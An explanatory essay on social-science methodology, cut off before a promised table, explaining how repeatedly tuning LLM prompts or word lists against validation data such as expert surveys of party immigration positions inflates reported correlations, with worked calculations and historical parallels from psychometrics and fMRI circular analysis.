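# Overfitting to validation data: why tuning a text model on external validation data weakens the evidence that it is valid

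## What it means to validate a text measure

Overfitting to validation data happens when a researcher adjusts a model until it does well on the data meant to test it. The model then tends to score higher on that data than it would on new data. The problem is familiar in statistics and machine learning. It takes a particular form in the social sciences, where researchers use computers to turn documents into measurements and then have to show that the measurements mean what the researchers think they mean.

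A text model is any procedure that turns documents into scores or labels. Some are word lists, which score a document by counting the listed words it contains. Topic models group words that tend to occur together. Classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled. With a large language model such as GPT-4o, the researcher sends each document with a written instruction, called a prompt, and gets back a label or a number.

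Scores like these become a measure once a researcher uses them to represent a construct, a concept such as ideology, loneliness or hostility to immigration that nobody can observe directly. The researcher infers the construct from the scores, and that inference can be wrong even when the software works perfectly. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026) gives the example of a prompt for detecting whether a text mentions AI safety, which does not necessarily measure how worried the text's author is about AI safety. In the same paper, repeated runs of a language model agreed almost perfectly, at 0.994 to 0.996 on an index whose maximum is 1. That agreement does not show that the scores measure the construct, because a model can make the same mistake on every run.

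A text measure needs validating for each new use. Ruedin and Morales (2017), in *Estimating Party Positions on Immigration*, compared several ways of placing parties on that issue, using 283 election manifestos from eight West European countries. Hand coding agreed well with expert judgements. Three automated methods, all based on the words in a manifesto, agreed closely with the experts in some cases and poorly in others. Part of the difficulty is that the language parties use about immigration changes. They may discuss it mainly in connection with crime at one election and with cultural diversity at the next, and a word list built for the first will miss much of the second.

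### Forty manifestos and an expert survey

Suppose a researcher wants to measure how hostile parties are to immigration. She asks a language model to score each of 40 party manifestos from 0 to 10. To check the scores, she compares them with a criterion, meaning independent information about the same parties. This is called external validation because the criterion comes from outside the texts and labels used to build the measure.

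The obvious criterion is the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists place a country's parties on numerical scales. Rovny, Polk and colleagues (2025) report in *The 2024 Chapel Hill Expert Survey on political party positioning in Europe* that 609 specialists covered 279 parties in 31 countries for the 2024 wave, and that researchers who estimate party positions with language models still rely on the survey as their standard benchmark. Ruedin and Morales describe its immigration item as running from strong opposition to a tough policy (0) to strong preference for one (10). The item measures something close to hostility but not identical to it, since a party can want strict limits and still write about migrants politely.

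The comparison yields a correlation, which is 0 when the two sets of scores have no linear relation and 1 when they fall exactly on an upward-sloping line. If the correlation is 0.60 across only 40 parties, the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.35 to 0.77.

### Two meanings of "validation"

Much confusion about validating a text measure comes from the word "validation." In machine learning, a developer usually splits the labelled data into three parts. The developer trains the model on a training set, tries several versions on a validation set, and runs the version that does best there on an unused test set. The test set is needed because the chosen version's validation score, having been used to select it, is not a reliable forecast of later performance.

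In psychological testing and survey research, validating a measure means gathering evidence to persuade a sceptic that its scores capture the construct it is meant to measure.

The sentence "we validated the prompt on 200 hand-coded speeches" can mean two things. In machine learning, it means the researchers chose the prompt that agreed best with the codes, whereas in measurement, it means they used the codes to evaluate a finished prompt. If they did both with the same speeches, the reported agreement is partly a result of the selection. It helps to call a machine-learning validation set "development data" and to reserve "held-out data" for data that played no part in any choice about the model.

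"Prediction" also has two meanings. Low, Mair and colleagues, in *Text Psychometrics*, point out that machine-learning researchers use it for guesses about new samples, while psychologists often use it for an association within the data they fitted. They also describe a double standard among psychologists, who check many properties when they publish a questionnaire, including stability over time and coverage of the whole construct, but mainly report how well the model predicts human coders' labels when they use language processing.

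### Three kinds of evidence

*ValiText* (Birkenmaier, Wagner and Lechner, 2023; spelled ValiTex in some drafts) is a framework meant to make the validation of text measures more systematic. It is based on a review of validation practice and consultations with experts, and it divides the evidence for a text measure into three kinds.

Substantive evidence is the theoretical case for the measure. The researcher with the manifestos would define hostility, say whether a call for lower numbers counts as hostile, and justify scoring whole manifestos instead of sentences. Birkenmaier and colleagues also suggest that two or more people code a sample by hand first. If human coders cannot find the construct in the texts, a computer will probably measure something else.

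Structural evidence comes from examining the model and its output. For example, a model of populism should give weight to words like "elite" or "establishment". Researchers can also read the documents with the highest and lowest scores, group the errors by party or country, or add a negation to a sentence and check whether its score changes.

External evidence comes from comparing the scores with independent information. The framework's checklist recommends a comparison with human-coded texts for every type of method. It lists expert surveys and the prediction of real-world outcomes as optional.

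Birkenmaier and colleagues use Samory and colleagues' study of sexism in social media posts as their worked example, and it has all three kinds of evidence. For substantive evidence, the researchers took the four dimensions of sexism in their codebook from earlier research. For structural evidence, they inspected the words that drove each model's predictions and analysed the misclassified posts. For external evidence, they compared the models' labels with human ones.

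Birkenmaier and colleagues argue that a strong external result is not enough to validate a measure, because even a badly biased model may correlate with a criterion for misleading reasons. They also expect the model to change during the structural stage, and consider it ready only afterwards for a test on "information unrelated to the training and optimization process". An expert survey that has guided the choice of prompt no longer fits that description. Their own advice is slightly at odds with this requirement. Since there are no universal cut-offs for a good result, they say, a researcher might pick the best performer among several competing models, although a footnote warns of the danger of choosing a winner regardless of theory. In a tutorial on *ValiText*, Birkenmaier (2024) also concedes that researchers fill in the checklist themselves and may read its steps in a way that favours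 their results.

### Convergent, discriminant and criterion evidence

Two older terms from psychology are still useful for describing external evidence. Convergent validity means that measurements of the same construct correlate with one another, and discriminant validity means that they correlate more strongly than measurements of different constructs do (*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, 2026).

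*How Green Is Your Manifesto?* (Corti and Siraj, 2026) provides convergent evidence for a measure close to the one in the running example. Three language models scored the sentences of 41 manifestos from the 2024 European Parliament election for their stance on environmental protection and on climate change. Corti and Siraj averaged the scores and compared 25 parties with the Chapel Hill expert placements. The rank correlations were 0.82 for environmental protection and 0.86 for climate change, but the intervals were wide (0.61 to 0.92 for environmental protection). The models also placed parties greener than the experts did, by roughly three-quarters of a point on a five-point range, a gap that a correlation does not measure. Each batch of sentences went to the models under a line naming the party, so some of the agreement may reflect what the models had already learned about these parties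 from other texts. Corti and Siraj acknowledge this and plan a run without the label.

Discriminant evidence is important for a measure of immigration positions because parties that oppose immigration often oppose the European Union too. Rovny and colleagues found a correlation of 0.53 between positions on the two issues across the parties in the 2024 survey. Suppose the researcher's scores correlate at 0.80 with the experts' immigration placements and are related to the EU placements only through immigration. Among parties like those in the survey, the scores should then correlate with the EU placements at about 0.80 × 0.53 = 0.42. If the correlation were 0.75, the model would probably be picking up a broader nationalism.

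Criterion evidence, in the narrow sense, is an association with an outcome that the construct ought to predict. *Measuring Psychological Constructs from Social Media Text* (2026) gives an example from Keep, a Chinese fitness app, where researchers scored users' posts for psychological constructs and could compare the scores with records of how long they exercised. For the manifestos, the outcome might be how a party's members later voted on asylum bills.

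The labels vary between fields. Low and colleagues classify agreement with human codes as criterion validity, while other writers call it convergent validity. Overfitting can weaken the evidence under either label, since a researcher can tune a model to match a voting record as easily as a survey.

### What can change after the first correlation

Tuning is any choice about a model that comes after seeing how well it does on some data. Having seen 0.60, the researcher can still change nearly everything:

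- The prompt. She can add a definition of hostility, or ask about one sentence at a time. Le Mens and Gallego (2023), in *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging*, scored British manifestos sentence by sentence and also in a single prompt, and correlated the single-prompt scores with expert placements.
- The model. In Corti and Siraj's study GPT-4o treated about 4% of the sentences as relevant, against 23% for Claude and 25% for Gemini, on identical text and instructions.
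- The scale. It may or may not have a neutral midpoint, and a manifesto's silence on immigration may count as zero or as missing.
- The cut-off. She has to decide how many relevant sentences a manifesto needs before its score counts. For one German satirical party, each model found only one or two among 43.
- The preprocessing. Scanned pages, bullet points and headings all affect what reaches the model.
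- The criterion itself. She can switch to an earlier wave of the survey, or to its question about whether immigrants should assimilate. She can drop coalitions that the experts did not rate as one party. She can also report a different coefficient. Corti and Siraj give both the rank and the linear correlation, and the higher of the two is 0.86 on each issue, though it is the linear one for environmental protection and the rank one for climate change.

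Three prompts, three models and two options for each of the other four items make 144 versions of the study. Most would be defensible, and unless she fixed her choices beforehand in a preregistration (a dated public record of them), a reader cannot tell how many she tried. A researcher can try several versions without acting in bad faith. Corti and Siraj openly list several of these decisions as unsettled and describe improvements for a next round. If they check the improved version against the same 25 parties, they will already have seen the old correlation when they compute the new one.

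### What researchers do in practice

In *Validating LLMs in social science*, Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) searched 2,143 papers published in eight leading journals between 2022 and September 2025 for studies that prompted a language model to measure a social concept. They found 27 papers with 50 measurement tasks. All 27 appeared in the five journals outside sociology.

Researchers most often checked convergent validity, comparing the model's output with another measure of the same construct. They did this in 38 of the 50 tasks, according to the paper's chart (the running text has 39). For 8 tasks, in six papers, they reported no validation. They reported only one kind of evidence for 28 of the 42 tasks they did validate. Some comparisons used few human labels, as in one dataset of 68,000 posts of which humans had coded 50. In 29 tasks the researchers defined the concept with no more than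 a word or short phrase, which leaves readers unsure what the two measures agree on.

Some of the papers also report tuning. In 9 tasks, researchers refined the prompt by informal trial and error against gold-standard data, meaning labels they treated as correct, such as human annotations. In one more task, they used an automated procedure. Ten tasks out of 50 is probably a minimum, since the count includes only tuning that researchers reported. Desai and colleagues do not say how many of the ten used the same labels to refine the prompt and to calculate the published agreement, which would be the most useful number for judging the evidence.

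The researcher with the 40 manifestos is in the same position. Suppose that after a week of rewording her prompt and a change of model, her correlation has risen from 0.60 to 0.81. The calculation is correct, and the experts who filled in the survey knew nothing of her prompt, but their answers have still shaped it. Arithmetic can partly separate improvement from luck that she selected, though methodologists disagree about what she should do with the result. The remaining question is what the 0.81 still shows about her measure.

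## How repeated tuning inflates a validation result

The correlation between a text measure and an expert survey depends partly on how well the measure tracks the experts' judgements in general, and partly on which parties are in the sample. Forty different parties would give a somewhat higher or lower figure, even with the same prompt and the same model. Statisticians call this difference sampling error:

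observed score = true quality + sampling error

Here, a prompt's true quality is the correlation it would reach across a very large number of similar parties. A prompt can have high true quality without being valid, because its scores can correlate with an immigration survey by picking up a broader nationalism.

If the researcher fixes one prompt before she looks at the survey, error is as likely to raise its score as to lower it. If she instead tries several prompts and keeps the one with the highest observed score, that prompt may have come first because it is good or because error happened to raise its score. The chosen prompt's score is therefore too high on average, even though the error in each individual score was unbiased before she chose.

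### The best of twenty equal prompts

The size of this effect is easiest to calculate on Fisher's z scale, which converts a correlation r into z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]. On this scale, sampling error is close to normally distributed, and its typical size, called the standard error, is 1/√(n − 3) for n documents, whatever the true correlation. For 40 manifestos, the standard error is 1/√37, or 0.164.

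Suppose that every prompt the researcher could write has the same weak true correlation with the survey, 0.30, which is 0.310 on the z scale. She tries 20 of them, and we assume for now that their errors are independent. The chance that a single prompt's error stays below one standard error is about 84%. The chance that all 20 do is 0.84²⁰, or about 3%, so at least one error will almost certainly be larger. On average, the largest of 20 normal errors is 1.87 standard errors. With a standard error of 0.164, the best-scoring prompt has an expected z of 0.310 + 1.87 × 0.164 = 0.616, which converts back to a correlation of about 0.55.

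She would report 0.55 for a measure whose true correlation is 0.30. With 100 tries, the expected largest error rises to 2.51 standard errors, and the best try has an observed correlation of about 0.62. Using more documents greatly reduces this inflation. With 400 manifestos, the standard error falls to 0.050, and the best of 20 tries has an observed correlation of about 0.38.

| Prompts tried | 40 manifestos, independent errors | 400 manifestos, independent errors | 40 manifestos, errors correlated at 0.9 |
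|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

Most of the inflation comes early. With 40 manifestos, the first five tries add 0.16 to the validation result, while going from 20 tries to 100 adds only another 0.07, so trying even a few prompts inflates the result.

The usual confidence interval is misleading here because its formula assumes a single prompt chosen in advance. For the best of 100 prompts, it runs from about 0.38 to 0.78, which excludes the true value of 0.30. Significance tests fail in the same way. If all 20 prompts had a true correlation of zero, the best would still show about 0.30. With 40 cases, a positive correlation of about 0.31 counts as significant at the 5% level, and there is a 40% chance that at least one of the 20 prompts would reach it.

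### Why similar prompts inflate less

Twenty versions of one prompt make correlated errors. If the sample happens to contain several parties whose manifestos are unusually blunt about immigration, nearly every version will do well on them. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, found this pattern in a competition to predict the quality of photographs. They randomly split the held-out data in half 20 times and rescored the 50 leading entries on each half. On a given split, most entries did better on the same half. They attribute this to the best entries using related methods and getting roughly the same photographs wrong.

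Each prompt's error has a part that all the prompts share and a part of its own. The shared part raises or lowers every score equally, so picking the best prompt cannot exploit it. If the errors of any two prompts correlate at 0.9, only a tenth of each prompt's error variance is its own, and the spread that selection can exploit shrinks to √0.1, or about 0.32, of what it would be if the errors were independent. The best of 20 prompts on 40 manifestos then scores about 0.39 instead of 0.55. An error correlation of 0.9 therefore reduces the inflation from selection about as much as ten times the data would.

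The shared error remains, however. A sample that happens to be favorable raises the score of every prompt, so comparing prompts on that sample won't reveal the error.

The same arithmetic applies to the researcher's rise from 0.60 to 0.81. If she tried all 144 versions of her study, and each had a true correlation of 0.60 and independent errors, the best would show about 0.81, so selection could account for her entire improvement. If the errors correlated at 0.9, the best would show only about 0.68, and a result of 0.81 would suggest that some versions were really better than others. Rewordings of one prompt probably have highly correlated errors. Errors may be more independent across models, given how much the models in Corti and Siraj's study disagreed about which sentences were relevant.

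### When some prompts really are better

I have assumed so far that all prompts are equally good, which is the least favourable case for tuning. Prompts usually differ in quality, so a high score is evidence of both a better prompt and good luck.

Suppose the true correlations of the prompts she might write vary around 0.30, with about two-thirds of them between 0.21 and 0.39. On the z scale this is a spread of 0.10, against a sampling error of 0.164 with 40 manifestos. The real share of the winner's lead over the average prompt is the variance of true quality divided by the total variance, 0.0100/(0.0100 + 0.0270), or 27%. The best of 20 prompts therefore shows a correlation of about 0.58 but has a true correlation of about 0.39. Selection has found a better-than-average prompt but overstated its correlation by about 0.19. With 400 manifestos, the winner shows about 0.48 and has a true correlation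 of 0.44. In both cases the winner's expected score on new parties is lower than its winning score, which statisticians call regression to the mean.

Recent experiments with automatic prompt tuning show that a validation gain can be partly real and partly luck. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) used one language model to rewrite the instructions of another, which searches documents and writes reports with citations. They compared seven versions of the instructions on 24 validation tasks and kept the one with the highest average score. The score on those tasks rose by 0.202, from 0.672 to 0.874. On 500 new tasks about other topics, it rose by 0.079 (95% interval 0.051 to 0.107), from 0.702 to 0.781. Reporting only the validation result would have overstated the gain by a factor of about two and a half.

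Lumer and colleagues attribute the gap to selection on a small sample using noisy scores from other language models. About a quarter of the difference between the two gains arises because the original instructions scored 0.030 lower on the 24 tasks than on the 500. In two more runs of the same procedure, one gained 0.290 on validation and 0.130 on new tasks, and the other gained 0.147 and 0.112. All three runs found a real improvement, but the validation gain was a poor guide to its size.

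The real part of the gain came largely from rules that a person could have written, such as putting the answer first and attaching one claim to each citation. When Lumer and colleagues kept only these rules, they recovered 0.047 of the total 0.083 gain on 100 new tasks, though with so few tasks the interval around 0.047 includes zero. Tuning can also do harm. When the model rewriting the instructions received a single overall score instead of comments on each aspect of quality, the rewritten instructions scored on average 0.040 higher in validation but 0.021 lower on new tasks.

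In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) ran a similar tool for up to three rounds on tasks in law, mathematics, general knowledge, privacy and following instructions. Across 17 edited prompts, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 percentage points on validation data and 5.2 points on test data. Twelve of the prompts improved on validation data, but three of those did worse than the originals on test data. One of the three, for deciding whether a statement is hearsay, gained 12 points on validation data, or three of 25 examples. On the 49 test examples, it corrected eight answers and made nine others wrong.

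Small development sets can hide real differences between prompts. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts tied at 16 correct answers out of 24 on development data but differed by 8.34 percentage points on 120 held-out examples. The standard error of a score of 16 out of 24 is about 9.6 percentage points, so the tie is weak evidence about which prompt is better.

In *Prompt-Space Meta-Learning Does Not Transfer Across Users* (2026), nine versions of a prompt scored an average of 0.094 lower on test data than on validation data. The version with the best validation score, 0.872, scored 0.755 on the test, below the median of the nine. The paper attributes the average drop to over-optimism from selection, but selection explains only part of it, because all nine versions dropped, including the starting prompt, and choosing a winner does not inflate the losers' scores. A harder test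 sample probably explains much of the shared drop, and about 0.02 of the winner's drop is specific to that version.

Validation data can still help find better prompts. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) compared always adopting the newest prompt with checking candidates on validation data first. Checking one candidate at a time brought no significant improvement (p = 0.44), but choosing among five did (p = 0.0014). The paper concludes that the benefit came mainly from having more chances to find a good prompt. Validation did not help in many of its other experiments.

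### When each try builds on the last

The best-of-20 calculation assumes that the researcher could have written all 20 prompts before seeing any result. In practice, she usually bases each new prompt on earlier results, keeping changes that raised the correlation and dropping those that lowered it. This is adaptive reuse of the validation data, and it can inflate a result much further.

Blum and Hardt illustrate the danger with a trick for climbing the public ranking of a machine-learning competition, where entrants submit lists of predicted labels and learn how many are right. In a slightly stronger version, someone has 1,000 held-out speeches, each labeled hostile or not hostile, but cannot see the labels. She can submit a list of 1,000 predicted labels and learn its accuracy, up to 1,000 times.

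1. She makes every list by tossing a coin for each speech. The lists score around 50%, with a standard error of 1.6 points.
2. She keeps each list that scores above 50% and reverses each list that scores below it, so that a list with 49% of its labels right becomes a list with 51% right. The average accuracy of the 1,000 lists is now about 51.3%.
3. She lets all the lists vote on each speech and takes the majority label.

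On any one speech, the correct label leads by about 25 votes on average, because each vote is right slightly more often than wrong. The standard deviation of that lead is about 32 votes, the square root of 1,000. The average lead is therefore about 0.8 standard deviations above zero, so the majority list is right on about 79% of the held-out speeches. On new speeches it scores 50%, because its labels are coin tosses. In Blum and Hardt's version, the entrant discards the lists that score below 50% instead of reversing them, and the same calculation gives about 71%.

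Each list's score contained a little information about the held-out labels, and the vote combined that information. The procedure doesn't look like training on those labels because it used only the scores.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) give a more realistic version in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 held-out cases, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label set by a coin toss. Their imaginary analyst follows a strategy they describe as common. She looks for attributes that correlate with the label in the training data and checks each on the held-out data. She keeps those whose correlations have the same sign and are large enough in both sets, then combines the strongest into a classifier. With 500 attributes, the classifier scored over 63% on the held-out data, although no classifier could have a true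 accuracy above 50%. Each check was a responsible use of the held-out data, but the score was inflated because she used the same data to choose the attributes and then to test the classifier built from them.

*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), an earlier paper by the same team, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, gives the formula for the simplest case. An analyst takes d attributes that are pure noise, gives each a plus or minus sign according to its average in n cases, and adds them up. The expected result on those cases is √(2/π) × √(d/n), or about 0.80 × √(d/n), although the true value is zero. The 0.8 in the voting example comes from the same formula, with d equal to n because there are as many lists as speeches.

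Word lists are vulnerable to this. Suppose the researcher takes 100 words whose frequency has nothing to do with immigration policy. She counts a word as hostile if it is more common in manifestos that the experts placed high, and as friendly if it is more common in those they placed low. If the words vary independently and she weights them equally, the finished list will correlate at about 0.79 with the expert survey across her 40 manifestos. A list of 20 such words would reach about 0.50, whereas the best single word out of 20 would reach about 0.30. Across new parties, all of these correlations would be zero on average.

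### Two rates of growth

Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) give the general result in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*. If an analyst fixes k models in advance and scores them all on the same n cases, the largest error in their scores grows in proportion to √(log k / n). If the analyst can use earlier scores to choose later models, that error can grow in proportion to √(k/n).

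The slower rate comes from adding up small probabilities. For a single model fixed in advance, the chance that its accuracy on n cases is off by more than ε is at most 2 exp(−2ε²n). For k such models, the chance that any of them is off by that much is at most k times this bound. With 1,000 models and 1,000 cases, there is at least a 95% chance that no accuracy is off by more than 7.3 percentage points. A million models would raise this limit only to 9.4 points, because the bound for each model falls so steeply as ε grows that a small increase in ε offsets the thousandfold increase in models.

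The guarantee does not cover the majority list, because that list did not exist until the scores came in. The difference is small after a few tries and very large after many, as the coin-toss lists show on 1,000 speeches:

| Lists submitted | Best single list | Majority vote of all lists |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 53% |
| 100 | 54% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 79% |

Moving from the slower rate to the faster one takes very little adaptivity. Feldman and colleagues point out that all the submissions in such an attack can be independent of one another, and only the final step that combines them has to depend on the scores.

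The faster rate is the worst case, and observed inflation on public benchmarks is usually far smaller. Feldman and colleagues prove that the number of submissions needed to reach a given inflation grows at least in proportion to the number of possible labels, so a scheme that sorts speeches into 20 topics is harder to overfit than a yes-or-no question about hostility. They also suggest counting only the hard-to-classify cases in n, which means inflation is smaller when most cases are clear. If 850 of the 1,000 speeches are so clear that every sensible prompt labels them correctly, and prompts are right half the time on the other 150, the true accuracy is 92.5%. The voting trick with 150 submissions would raise the score to about 96.8%. That gain of about four points is much smaller than 29 points, but it is enough to decide which of two prompts a paper recommends.

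### How the survey gets into the prompt

A researcher can overfit a language model to a survey through prompting alone, without ever training the model on the survey, because the mathematics of adaptive reuse does not depend on training. Blum and Hardt treat each new model as a function of all the earlier models and their scores, and that function can include any human judgement made along the way.

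Suppose she compares her scores with the experts' and notices that the model has placed a farmers' party much too low. She rereads its manifesto, finds several passages about border security, and adds a sentence to the prompt so that such passages count as hostile. The correlation goes up. The prompt now contains a rule based on the experts' view of that party. The rule may work for parties everywhere, or it may suit only the few parties in her sample that write about borders in that way. She can't use the same 40 manifestos to find out which, because she used them to come up with the rule.

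Even without looking at individual parties, she could still pass information from the validation data to the model. If she learns only whether the correlation rose or fell after each change, she receives one bit, a yes or no, per try. Dwork and colleagues (2015) prove that if a misleadingly good result has probability β for any fixed analysis, its probability is at most 2ᵇ × β after the analyst has received b bits about the data. Five yes-or-no answers could therefore raise the probability of a one-in-1,000 fluke to as much as 32 in 1,000. After ten answers the limit exceeds 1 and no longer guarantees anything. An analyst who uses the answers sensibly will usually stay well below these limits. Dwork and colleagues also list some of the ordinary ways held-out data influence a model, including the choice of settings and variables, the decision about when to stop, and the decisions an analyst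 makes after seeing results along the way.

Automatic tools make the transfer visible, because what they pick up appears in the prompts they write. In the experiment by Lumer and colleagues, the model that rewrote the instructions copied training questions into them, together with the correct answers. These took up 52% of one of the two winning prompts and 39% of the other. The copied material did not help. Even on the 24 training questions, the new instructions gained only 0.090, about the same as on new topics. Lumer and colleagues therefore attribute the gap to selection rather than memorised answers. Mitra and Mahmud found a much larger effect in a deliberate test of leakage. When their tool received the test examples as feedback, accuracy on them reached 95.3%, compared with 73.4% when it did not. A prompt can evidently store a lot of information about particular cases without any change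 to the model.

### Choosing the criterion afterwards

The researcher can produce the same inflation without changing the prompt if she compares its scores with several criteria and keeps the best result. Suppose she uses two waves of the expert survey, the survey's question about assimilation, and a set of hand-coded manifestos. If the true correlation with each is 0.30 and the errors correlate at 0.5, the highest of the four observed correlations will be about 0.40 on 40 manifestos. If the errors were independent, it would be about 0.45. Choosing between the rank and the linear correlation usually adds less inflation, because both are calculated from the same data and have similar errors.

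Changing the criterion also changes the claim that the correlation supports. A better prompt might at least measure hostility to immigration more accurately, but a different criterion leaves the measure as it was. The measure's agreement with a criterion about assimilation is evidence about assimilation, even if the paper still calls it a measure of hostility.

Dwork and colleagues (2014) describe choices such as which variables to follow, which comparisons to make and which tests to report as an implicit problem of multiple comparisons, which standard significance levels do not reflect. The problem is implicit because the analyst may have carried out only one analysis. For example, a researcher might look at a scatter plot, decide to exclude the coalitions, and calculate a single correlation. With different data, she might have excluded the small parties instead, or excluded nothing. Google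 Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) cites the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken's name for this problem, the garden of forking paths.

This also makes it hard to correct the result afterward. The best-of-k formula needs k, and even a careful log of every prompt and coefficient would list only the versions she ran, not those she would have run if the first results had been different.

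## The strict view: data used for tuning no longer count as evidence

Since the researcher cannot count the versions she would have tried, some methodologists conclude that she should not try to correct her 0.81. In their view, data that have guided the choice of a measure no longer count as evidence that the measure is valid. She can keep using the 40 manifestos to improve her prompt, but she needs other data to show that it works.

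Psychologists who built aptitude tests had reached this position by 1950, and brain researchers argued over it again in 2009. Both groups worried mainly about how much tuning inflates the results. A further argument, about how much a successful check can prove, applies even when the inflation is small.

### A test that could not measure anything

Test-builders in the first half of the twentieth century worked much as the researcher does. They wrote more questions than they needed, gave them to a group of students or job applicants, and kept the questions whose answers best matched a criterion such as grades. Or they used regression to find the weights for several tests that together best predicted the criterion. *The Early Roots of Statistical Learning in the Psychometric Literature* (De Rooij, Pratiwi and colleagues, 2019) quotes Selmer Larson's 1931 warning that a correlation obtained with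 fitted weights is likely to be "deceptively large". Larson worked out a formula for the expected shrinkage, and others refined it, but such formulas rest on assumptions that real data often violate. Many investigators therefore took the weights from one sample and tried them on a second, which psychologists came to call cross-validation.

Edward Cureton's "Validity, Reliability, and Baloney" (1950) made the case with a mock test. Cureton scored its items by tossing tags, so chance alone decided whether a student got an item right. He picked the items that happened to correlate with the students' grades, then calculated the validity of the resulting test on the same students. The test appeared to predict grades. In *Voodoo and circularity errors*, Vul and Pashler (2012) use Cureton's word, "Baloney", for estimates of predictive power obtained this way.

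Suppose such a test uses 80 tags as items in a class of 30 students. Each item's true correlation with grades is zero, but chance typically moves the correlation observed in a single class about 0.19 up or down. The 20 items with the highest correlations will therefore average about 0.23. Their total correlates more strongly with grades in that class, at about 0.73, just as adding up the meaningless words in the hostility list produced a stronger correlation.

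Cureton gave the general explanation a year later. Regression finds the best possible weights for the sample in hand, but "it fits the errors as well as the systematic trends in the data". He already used the word "over-fits". His "validation sample" was the sample used to fit the weights, almost the reverse of current usage.

Charles Mosier, who spoke at the same 1950 symposium, separated finding the weights from testing how well the weighted total predicts. Any sample will do for finding the weights, but Mosier wrote that the test needs "a separate, independent sample". Setting aside half the data for testing is wasteful, so he also proposed splitting the sample in half, fitting weights in each half and testing them on the other. De Rooij and colleagues regard this as the first version of K-fold cross-validation, with K equal to 2.

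Mosier's design works better for a regression than for a person writing prompts, because a regression program starts from scratch on the second half. If the researcher develops one prompt on 20 manifestos and then another on the remaining 20, she writes the second knowing everything she learned from the first, including which parties the experts placed high, so her two tests would no longer be independent of her tuning.

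A separate sample can also be too similar to the old one. In a simulation reported in *Fooling Yourself with Cross-Validation*, equations derived from unrepresentative samples performed well on test cases from the same sample, even though they were known to be invalid in the wider population. Splitting one sample guards against fitting chance features of one half, but not against distortions that both halves share. Suppose the experts who answered the survey tended to rate nationalist parties as tough on immigration whatever their manifestos contained. A prompt tuned on half of those parties would do well on the other half because it would reproduce the experts' habit.

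### Circular analysis in brain research

In 2009 the psychologist Hal Pashler sent Cureton's paper to the statistician Andrew Gelman, who published Pashler's letter in *A longstanding principle in statistics* (Gelman, 2009). Pashler wrote that the problem in Cureton's paper also affected many brain-imaging studies: "Just swap voxels for items". Voxels are the small cubes of tissue into which a scan divides the brain, and a scan contains tens of thousands of them or more.

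Neuroscientists call the error circular analysis or double dipping. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* defines it as using the same data first to characterise the variables to be tested and then to draw statistical inferences from them. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues gave the standard account in "Circular analysis in systems neuroscience" (2009). Vul and Pashler cite the group's estimate that 40% to 56% of papers contained some form of it.

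Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, questioned studies of 10 or 20 people that reported correlations above 0.8 between activity in a brain region and a personality score. Personality scores rarely have a reliability above 0.8, or voxel measurements above 0.7, so even a perfect underlying relation would produce a measured correlation of only about √(0.8 × 0.7), or roughly 0.75. Vul and colleagues asked the researchers how they had calculated the correlations. In 28 of the 53 papers whose researchers answered, the researchers had correlated the personality score with every voxel, kept the voxels that passed a threshold, and reported the correlation for those voxels in the same data.

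To show the effect outside neuroscience, Vul and colleagues offered to sell for $50 a list of stocks whose daily changes correlated at −0.87 with the temperature at a weather station in Alaska. They had found the stocks by checking 3,315 of them over ten trading days and keeping those with the strongest correlations.

In *Reply to comments on "Puzzlingly high correlations in fMRI studies"* (2009), Vul, Harris and colleagues note that even defenders of the methods they had criticised conceded that the correlations were inflated. The defenders argued that the correlations were only illustrations, and that the real inference was a significance test across the whole brain that already allowed for the number of voxels. Vul and colleagues accept that such a test, done properly, can show that a correlation differs from zero, but they object that published papers had treated the inflated correlations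 as measures of strength. One paper had compared a brain region that "explained" 74% of the variation in a trait with a questionnaire that explained 16%.

This exchange narrows the strict view. Data that have guided selection can still show that an association exists, provided the test allows for every candidate, but they can't show how strong it is. A tougher test makes the estimate of strength worse, since only the luckiest results pass. If the researcher allows for 20 prompts, a correlation across 40 manifestos has to reach about 0.43 to count as significant. Any prompt that passes will therefore show at least 0.43, even if its true correlation is 0.20. Strength matters for validity because even a measure of general nationalism would correlate above zero with the survey.

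Vul and Pashler call the reported correlation strengths "effectively uninterpretable", because the amount of inflation depends on the true correlation, which the study set out to estimate. When one team recalculated a correlation of about 0.81 with independent data, it fell to about 0.56, so the share of variation explained fell from about 66% to 31%. At the time of the reply, Vul and colleagues knew of no other such reanalysis.

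### How much a pass can prove

The other argument is about evidence rather than the size of the correlation. A check supports a measure only if an invalid measure would probably have failed it.

Suppose the researcher counts any correlation above a preset threshold as a pass, and that an invalid measure has a 5% chance of passing and a valid one an 80% chance. If she fixes one prompt and runs the check once, a pass is 16 times as likely for a valid measure as for an invalid one. By Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, a pass therefore multiplies the odds that the measure is valid by 16. A sceptic who had given the measure a 20% chance of being valid (odds of 1 to 4) should raise that to 80% (odds of 4 to 1).

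Now suppose she tries 20 versions and reports that the measure passed. The versions share the same basic approach, so assume that they are either all valid or all invalid, and that their errors are independent. If they are all invalid, the chance that every one fails is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so at least one will pass 64% of the time. If they are all valid, at least one is practically certain to pass. The reported pass therefore multiplies the odds that the measure is valid by 1/0.64, or about 1.6, which raises the sceptic's probability from 20% to 28%.

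The calculation is severe because it assumes that the versions' results are independent. When versions share most of their errors, as rewordings of one prompt probably do, an invalid approach that fails once will probably fail again. The table shows the factor by which a reported pass multiplies the odds that the approach is valid, with the pass rate for a single try held at 5% for an invalid approach and 80% for a valid one.

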